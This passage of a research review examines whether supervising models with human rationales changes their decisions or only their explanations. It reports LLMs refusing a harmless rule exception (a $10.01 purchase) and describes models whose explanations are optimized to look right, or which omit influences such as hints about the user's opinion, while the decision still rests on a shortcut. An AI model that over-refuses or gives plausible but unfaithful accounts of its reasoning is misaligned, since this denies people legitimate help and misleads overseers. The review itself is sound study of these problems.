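The corrected marks provide some evidence that regularization isn't the full explanation. If the benefit came only from interfering with learning, the accuracy of the marks shouldn't matter. But with complete object lists, attention supervision did 2.2 points worse when it used the inaccurate marks. For HINT and SCR the difference was less than a point, so human importance probably adds only a small benefit beyond regularization.

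Regularization could also account for part of the neural harmonizer's success. The study compared harmonized networks with networks that had learned only to categorize, so it can't separate the effect of human maps from the effect of any extra constraint. ViT, which gained the most, has fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks, so it may benefit from almost any constraint. Training a version on maps from the wrong photographs would separate the two effects.

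### Mixed results for text

In 2025 studies of text, the effect of importance supervision on accuracy ranged from a loss to a substantial gain. Eilertsen and colleagues found almost no change when they used human highlights to train BERT to recognize hate speech. Its F1 score was 0.682, compared with 0.674 for ordinary BERT and 0.699 for another method that also used human highlights. The overlap between the model's attention and people's highlights, however, rose from 0.13 to 0.54. Raising λ from 0 to 100 barely changed the F1 score. In Portuguese, the F1 score was 0.903 without highlights and 0.910 with them, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

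The supervised model was worse than published versions of BERT at telling toxic posts from normal ones when both mentioned an identity group (0.714 against 0.762). Training on the highlights probably did not cause this gap, because the score stayed between 0.711 and 0.722 at every strength of supervision, including none.

Accuracy may have held up because Eilertsen and colleagues supervised only one of BERT's 144 attention heads, each of which has its own attention weights. The rest of the network could continue to classify posts much as before.

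Nguyen and colleagues used an older type of network with a single attention layer just before the decision. Supervision did not reduce its performance on hate speech or restaurant reviews, but it did on e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers blame the annotation instructions, which led people to leave words that appeared in both sentences unhighlighted. Those words can matter a great deal to whether one sentence follows from the other, so the highlights steered the model away from useful evidence.

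Highlights can also be a poor use of experts' time. In *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained two models to identify where a cancer began from 87,252 pathology reports. Specialists had highlighted the passages that supported the diagnosis, and the researchers added these to the training data as separate texts. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equal number of additional reports:

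| Training data | Simpler model | Model with added attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 88.5% | 90.0% |
| Reports and 96,679 highlighted passages | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Reports and 96,679 more reports | 90.3% | 90.8% |
| Highlighted passages only | 80.1% | 78.0% |
| Reports without the highlighted passages | 88.1% | 90.0% |

The highlighted passages did no harm, but additional reports helped more, so Metzner and colleagues advise anyone who mainly wants accuracy to label new reports instead of highlighting old ones. Highlights helped more with the rare cancers, at least in the model with added attention layers, whose F1 score rose from 0.597 to 0.617 when every type of cancer counted equally. But when the researchers added only 100 to 1,000 passages for each of ten common cancers, overall performance tended to fall.

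The most surprising result, in the last row of the table, is that removing the passages specialists considered decisive barely affected accuracy, presumably because the rest of a report contains so many other clues. Those passages made up only about 4% of the text. In this task, as with the correlated essay features, a model can reach the right answer without the evidence people cite, so training it to use that evidence can do little to improve accuracy.

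The broadest of these studies, *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025), supervised the attention of four small language models on 14 tasks. The average F1 score rose in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task, about what we would expect if the highlights had no effect and the scores varied at random. Only ten of the improvements were consistent when the researchers resampled the training runs, and five of those were BERT's.

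BERT's F1 score for deciding whether a sentence contains an argument rose by 14% on topics that were not in the training data but by only 1% on familiar topics. Models tend to learn this task by picking up the vocabulary of particular topics, which doesn't help on new ones, so it makes sense that highlights helped most there. The result doesn't hold for language models in general, since Pythia and GPT-Neo did not benefit on either kind of topic.

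### Vision-language models in 2026

Evidence about recent vision-language models is mostly indirect, because researchers have tended to supervise them with something other than human importance maps. Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, use the model's own reasoning instead. When a reasoning step mentions an object, another program locates that object in the image, and training pushes the model's attention toward it. This improved the model's performance on later tasks.

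Berger and colleagues also considered a version of the random-map problem. The models' attention tends to drift toward the border of the image, so any training that pulled it back to the center might have helped. They found that centering attention did not explain the gains. However, the model adapted mainly by writing shorter reasoning steps that referred to larger regions. This made the steps easier to match with its existing attention. The study therefore supports the benefit of consistency between reasoning and attention more strongly than the benefit of humanlike attention.

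Teaching a model to point to the right object does not replace importance supervision. *VIGOR* (2026) tested models whose developers had trained them to locate objects in their answers. That training changed the match between the models' attention and the correct evidence by at most 0.4 points on either of two measures.

Other studies find that models answer better when their attention is on the relevant regions. The correlation between accurate attention and good performance was 0.28 in *Information-Regularized Attention for Visual-Centric Reasoning* (2026) and 0.34 in *Mind's Eye* (2026), which uses visual puzzles. An easy picture could produce both accurate attention and correct answers, so these correlations don't show that one causes the other. *Mind's Eye* also found that models whose attention was most on target still did far worse than people, who scored above 80%, so redirecting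 attention can't do much for a model that can't use the information in the relevant regions.

### When accuracy holds

Accuracy is most likely to hold when the features people mark are enough to determine the right answer and the model has enough data to learn to use them. Ross and colleagues showed this with tiny colored pictures that either of two rules could classify perfectly. One rule was that all four corners had the same color, and the other was that three pixels in the top row all had different colors. Networks trained on labels alone always learned the corner rule. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, the networks switched to the top-row rule.

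With few training pictures, however, marking the corners to steer the network toward the top-row rule lowered accuracy. That rule is probably harder to learn, because three pixels can have different colors in 24 ways while four corners can match in only four. When the marks steered it toward the corner rule instead, the network needed fewer than 100 pictures to reach 95% accuracy, compared with almost 10,000 with labels alone. The same kind of annotation can therefore reduce or increase the data needed, depending on whether people prefer a rule that is easy for the model to learn.

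The strength of the supervision, λ, also matters. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the label error and the explanation term are about the same size. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference in their tests, but with a much larger λ the network ignored the labels and did no better than guessing. They warn against choosing λ by accuracy on held-out data that contain the same shortcut as the training data. A model that uses the shortcut would score well on such data, so this method would tend to lead to no supervision.

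None of this helps if people have marked the wrong features. In the mammogram study, the networks could learn to judge soft-tissue lesions without fine detail, so marking that detail as irrelevant would probably have done little harm to their accuracy there. But it would have lowered their accuracy on microcalcifications, which they needed fine detail to judge. Even experts may need to mark different features for different types of case.

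Training a model to rely on words that any annotator highlighted may be safer than using only the words that all of them highlighted. Kamp and colleagues mostly got better results with the broader set for hate speech. The narrower set can exclude words needed for correct classification, whereas a model trained on the broader set can still learn from the labels which highlighted words are useful.

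Developers can check whether human marks are helping by training one model on the real marks and another on marks shuffled between cases, with the same λ, then testing both on ordinary data and on data where the suspected shortcut fails. If the model trained on real marks does better only on the second kind of data, the marks are probably suppressing the shortcut. If the model trained on shuffled marks does just as well on both kinds, developers could skip the annotation and use a simpler form of regularization.

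## Does such training change the decision or only the explanation?

Training a model to rely on what people rely on can change its explanations much more than its decisions. The decisions change most when the training alters the model's input, and least when it only rewards explanations that look right.

Claims of "better explanations" can refer to three different changes. In the essay example, the model gives length a weight of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.1:

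| What improves | Weight on length in the explanation | Weight on length in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility only | Falls from 0.6 to 0.1 | Stays at 0.6 |
| Faithfulness only | Rises from 0.1 to 0.6 | Stays at 0.6 |
| The evidence used | Falls from 0.6 to 0.1 | Falls from 0.6 to 0.1 |

Someone who sees only the explanation can't tell whether training just made it more plausible or changed the evidence the model uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly warns that, for images, a map can overlap perfectly with the region people marked even if the model relies on something outside it.

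### Four aims at once

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, trained models that answer questions about pictures toward four aims besides accuracy:

- right answers when the model sees only the marked objects
- uncertainty when it sees only the unmarked objects
- indifference to the unmarked objects in the full picture
- an importance map that matches the marks

The largest gain came on CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes. When the common answers changed between training and testing, a model trained on labels alone was right 36.8% of the time. Hiding random objects during training raised this to 39.1%, and VisFIS reached 43.8%, 4.7 points more. With random marks, accuracy fell to 33.3%, so this gain did depend on marking the right objects.

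VisFIS improved the answers but not the maps, whose rank correlation with the marks was 0.23, compared with 0.29 for the model trained on labels alone. Training for maps that match the marks, without the other three aims, raised the correlation to 0.37 and accuracy under the shift to 41.6%.

Ying and colleagues examined four million predictions and found that plausibility was related to accuracy only when the explanations were also faithful. Among the most faithful explanations, the chance of a right answer rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible to about 90% for the most plausible. Among the least faithful, plausibility had essentially no relation to accuracy.

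The researchers also scored each model on tests of whether it was right for the right reasons, such as its accuracy with only the marked objects visible. These scores didn't help predict which models would cope with the shift. Ordinary accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy under the shift, and the correlation was 0.852 when the right-reason scores were added to the prediction.

One possible cause is that models can get better at such tests through practice. Training with random objects hidden, which uses no human marks, raised accuracy from 49% to 74% when only the human-marked objects were visible. Training on the marked objects themselves raised it to 77%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from getting used to incomplete pictures.

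### Clothes with planted shortcuts

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested the four aims separately on pictures in which they controlled the shortcut. They pasted images of clothing onto photographs, and the task was to say which of ten kinds of garment each picture showed. The shortcut was a colored square in the top left corner, a type of background that went with the garment, or a tint over the whole picture.

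The shortcut matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures. In the main test it was random, so it matched in 10%. A model that relied entirely on a shortcut that matched 95% of the time would therefore drop from 95% accuracy in training to 10% in the test.

The researchers could also show a model the garment alone on a plain background, or the shortcut alone. From these they calculated

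foreground preference = accuracy on the garment alone − accuracy on the shortcut alone

The experiments used a convolutional network (ResNet18) trained from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The explanation used in training was the input gradient.

Training on the garment alone improved the decisions most. It raised accuracy with random shortcuts by up to 4.8 points on average, with the clearest gains for the colored square and for backgrounds that nearly always matched. In those cases it usually raised the foreground preference too. Penalizing importance outside the garment, or matching the map to its outline, raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average. Even that figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the strength of each type of training based on how well the model did with random shortcuts.

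The explanations showed the opposite pattern. Penalizing or matching the maps raised the share of attribution that fell on the garment by up to 14 points on average, while training on the garment alone had a smaller effect. Teaching the models to be uncertain when the garment was absent rarely improved either the decisions or the explanations. Results were similar for the transformer, though it had less room to improve.

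The gain in attribution also depended on the attribution method. It was clear for three methods that, like the one used in training, are based on gradients, but weaker and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which alter parts of the picture. If the models had fully switched to relying on the garment, we would expect a clear gain with all six methods.

### When the explanation moves further than the behavior

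The most revealing case is ResNet18 trained toward all four aims together, with the colored square matching 95% of the time. Accuracy with random squares rose. The network became better at recognizing the garment alone and worse at guessing it from the square alone, and its maps moved substantially toward the garment. These results suggest that the training worked, but the explanations became less faithful.

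Dembinsky and colleagues measured faithfulness by deleting parts of a picture in two orders, from the most important to the least and the reverse:

faithfulness = sum over steps i of (L − M) × ((n − i + 1) / n)³

L is 1 if the answer stays the same after i deletions, starting with the least important part, and 0 if it changes. M is defined the same way, but the deletions start with the most important part, and n is the number of steps. The cubed term gives most of the weight to the early deletions.

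Suppose a picture has three parts (square, garment and rest), and a network's answer depends only on the square. A map that ranks the square first, the garment second and the rest last is faithful:

- Deleting from the top changes the answer at once, so M is 0, 0, 0.
- Deleting from the bottom changes it only at the last step, so L is 1, 1, 0.
- The score is 1 × 1 + 1 × (2/3)³ + 0 = 1.30.

If the map ranks the garment above the square, L and M are both (1, 0, 0) and the score is 0. The map is more plausible but describes this network badly.

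The real network did rely more on the garment after training, but its maps shifted toward the garment even more, so they understated the square's remaining influence. In the essay example, this would be like the weight on length falling to 0.1 in the explanation but only to 0.4 in the decision. The original network was easier to explain faithfully because its maps only had to highlight the square.

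The decision can improve even when faithfulness drops. With backgrounds that matched 95% of the time, training on the garment alone raised both accuracy and foreground preference, but faithfulness fell for all six attribution methods.

The results on the square alone also need some caution. Part of the combined training taught the network to be uncertain when something covered the garment. It could have learned to make no guess unless a garment was visible, but still used the square when making those guesses. Accuracy on complete pictures with random squares is better evidence, because a network can't raise that accuracy just by detecting that something is missing.

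### Why an optimized explanation is weak evidence

Dembinsky and colleagues compare the problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim for it directly. Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for a misleading gradient, but adding a penalty on the gradient does, because the model can lower the penalty either by ignoring the feature or by changing the gradient only where the penalty applies.

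Suppose that instead of multiplying length by 0.6, the essay model adds 0.6 to the score of any essay longer than average and subtracts 0.6 from any shorter one. Making an essay slightly longer now doesn't change its score, unless its length is almost exactly average. The gradient for length is therefore zero, and the importance profile changes from 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to 0.25, 0.75 and 0.

The decisions still depend heavily on length. Both versions of the model give the long essay with a weak argument (−1 for argument, 0 for clarity, 1 for length) a score of −0.1 + 0 + 0.6 = 0.5, so it passes. Cutting its length value from 1 to −1 lowers the total by 1.2 in both. But if a person had marked length as irrelevant, the new version would have a perfect explanation.

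*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network trained with a gradient penalty to classify points on a plane without relying on their vertical position. The boundary between the classes was almost vertical at every training point but curved in between, so vertical position still affected the answer. Making the whole network smoother straightened the boundary, but smoothing can also make it harder for a network to learn from the relevant features.

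Heo and colleagues therefore recommend changing the irrelevant features during training and requiring the right label each time. Large changes to essay length during training would expose the model that adds and subtracts 0.6.

This works less well when there are many irrelevant features. Heo and colleagues analyze a simple case with one relevant feature and D shortcuts, where the training adds random noise to each shortcut. The relevant feature gets K / (K + D) of the weight, where K is how precisely it indicates the answer. If K is 10, that is 91% with one shortcut but only 9% with 100, because the noise largely cancels out when the model averages the shortcuts. Combining the noise with a gradient penalty gave better results.

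Explanations can still be a useful training target if the penalty covers enough cases. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) penalize the largest gradient they can find in a neighborhood around each training case, instead of the gradient at the case itself. Their method made about 20% fewer errors than the best earlier methods and suppressed the shortcuts with marks on a fifth of the training cases. The weak results for matching maps in the clothing study may therefore apply mainly to methods that check gradients at single points.

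### Shortcuts inside the marked region

Marking the right region can't remove a shortcut that is also inside it. When Dembinsky and colleagues tinted a picture, they tinted the garment along with the background, so a network trained on the garment alone could still learn the label from the color. This type of training helped much less with tints than with squares.

An importance map is also less informative here, because it shows where the evidence is but not which property the model uses. If the map highlights the garment, the model could equally be using its color or its shape. Randomly varying the tint during training would be a more direct solution, since color would no longer predict the label.

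Medical images have the same problem. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained networks to detect enlarged hearts in X-rays from two collections. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one collection, and in testing 90% came from the other. For pneumonia, the researchers did the same with the direction from which the X-ray was taken. The table gives each network's AUC, the chance that it ranks a sick patient above a healthy one (0.5 is guessing), and the overlap between its gradient map and the relevant region:

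| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Pixels outside the region shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Same internal activity with and without shuffling | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Gradient penalty outside the region | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

For pneumonia, the gradient penalty produced the best maps, but the network's predictions were no better than chance. The network with the highest AUC had a slightly lower overlap than the one trained on labels alone. For enlarged hearts, shuffling the pixels outside the region gave the highest AUC and the lowest overlap.

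Viviano and colleagues suggest that the networks could still use shortcuts inside the region, since the masks did not remove them. The samples were small and the shifts deliberately extreme, so the size of these effects may not carry over to ordinary hospital data. But the results show that better maps and better decisions do not always occur together in real images, as well as in artificial ones.

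### Fine-tuning language models on people's reasons

People can give a language model written reasons instead of marked regions. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, asked 303 people and a range of models whether to break a rule in ten situations. In one, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has said not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest costs $10.01. About 92% of people would buy it, while the models nearly always refused.

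The researchers then fine-tuned two models, meaning that they trained them further on a small set of examples. Some versions learned from people's yes-or-no answers and others from the answers with explanations. The table shows the average gap between the models' refusal rates and people's, in percentage points:

| Fine-tuning | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Answers only | 29.3 | 16.2 |
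| Answers and explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers and explanations, tested on other situations | 23.6 | 15.8 |

The decisions changed, even in situations that were not part of the fine-tuning, and they also seem to depend on different evidence. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost regardless of how badly a request broke the rule. Afterward, their refusals varied with severity much as people's did. When the researchers shuffled the severity levels, no other order fitted people's answers better than the real one, so the models hadn't just learned to refuse less often.

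It is less clear that the explanations caused this. Gemini came slightly closer to people when it learned from answers alone. GPT-4o did better with explanations, but OpenAI's system rejected much of the training data, so the two GPT-4o versions learned from different numbers of people and partly different situations.

The models' stated reasons also came to resemble people's. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues converted each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and averaged the embeddings for each situation. After fine-tuning, the cosine similarity between the models' average and people's was between 0.99 and 1.

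That is weak evidence of shared reasoning, because averages can match even if the reasons for individual decisions don't. Matching answers alone would also produce some of the similarity. A model that always refuses gives reasons for refusing, so its average explanation will move toward people's once it starts giving the same answers they do. The fine-tuned models also wrote "yes" or "no" before the explanation, so the written explanation can't have influenced the answer.

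After training, a model can give better reasons that are less closely tied to its decision. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained four vision-language models to judge whether images were persuasive, using reasons written by larger models. The share of reasons that the image supported rose from 61.5% to 79.3%, and the reasons fitted the answers more often. But when the researchers edited an image to weaken the evidence a model had cited, the model's confidence in its answer dropped less often than before training. One of the four models accounted for most of this difference, and about a quarter of the edits didn't work as intended.

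Training can also aim for faithfulness directly. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) added a word or phrase to a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. For example, a model might classify staying late to finish a colleague's report as helpful, but not if the person does it "secretly". A faithful explanation should mention the added text if it changed the answer and leave it out otherwise.

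Cheah and colleagues first trained two small models to predict whether an added word would change their own answers. The correlation between the predictions and the actual effects rose from near zero to over 0.66, but the models still tended not to mention those words in their explanations. Rewarding them for mentioning a word exactly when it mattered raised the correlation between mention and influence to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on a task they hadn't trained on. If half of the added words matter and the model mentions half of them, a correlation of 0.66 means that 83% of the time the explanation correctly mentions a word that matters or omits one that doesn't.

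This makes the explanations more faithful, but the reward did not favor good evidence over bad, so a model can admit that an irrelevant word swayed it and still be swayed by it. The skill of admitting an influence also transferred poorly between random words and hints about the user's opinion, so it may not extend to other influences.

### Tests for a changed decision

To show that training changed a model's reasoning, researchers need to change the evidence and see what happens to the answers. For the essay model, the results should differ as follows:

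| Test | Only the explanation changed | The decision changed |
|---|---|---|
| Grade essays whose length is random | About as many errors as before | Fewer errors |
| Shorten a long essay that has a weak argument | A pass becomes a fail | It fails at either length |
| Measure importance by a method not used in training | Length still matters | Length matters little |

The change in length has to be large, because small changes would not detect a model that adds or subtracts a fixed amount. It also helps to hide features in a way the training didn't. For example, if a network was trained on garments against a plain gray background, researchers could test it on garments against unfamiliar photographs.

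Anyone who wants to use the explanations still needs a faithfulness test, but it should come after the tests of the decision. A model that relies on a shortcut can also score high, because the score measures whether the explanation fits the model.

The comparison with a model trained on shuffled annotations matters as much for written reasons as for maps. *Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction* (2023) found that randomly corrupted explanations helped models identify how two things in a sentence are related about as much as real ones did.

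The most direct test for a language model is to change both the fact its explanation cites and the fact it dismisses. Suppose a model fine-tuned on people's reasons called the toll-booth excuse irrelevant but accepted it from a driver who had borrowed the car. The theft would still be affecting its verdict, and the fine-tuning would have changed mainly its explanation.
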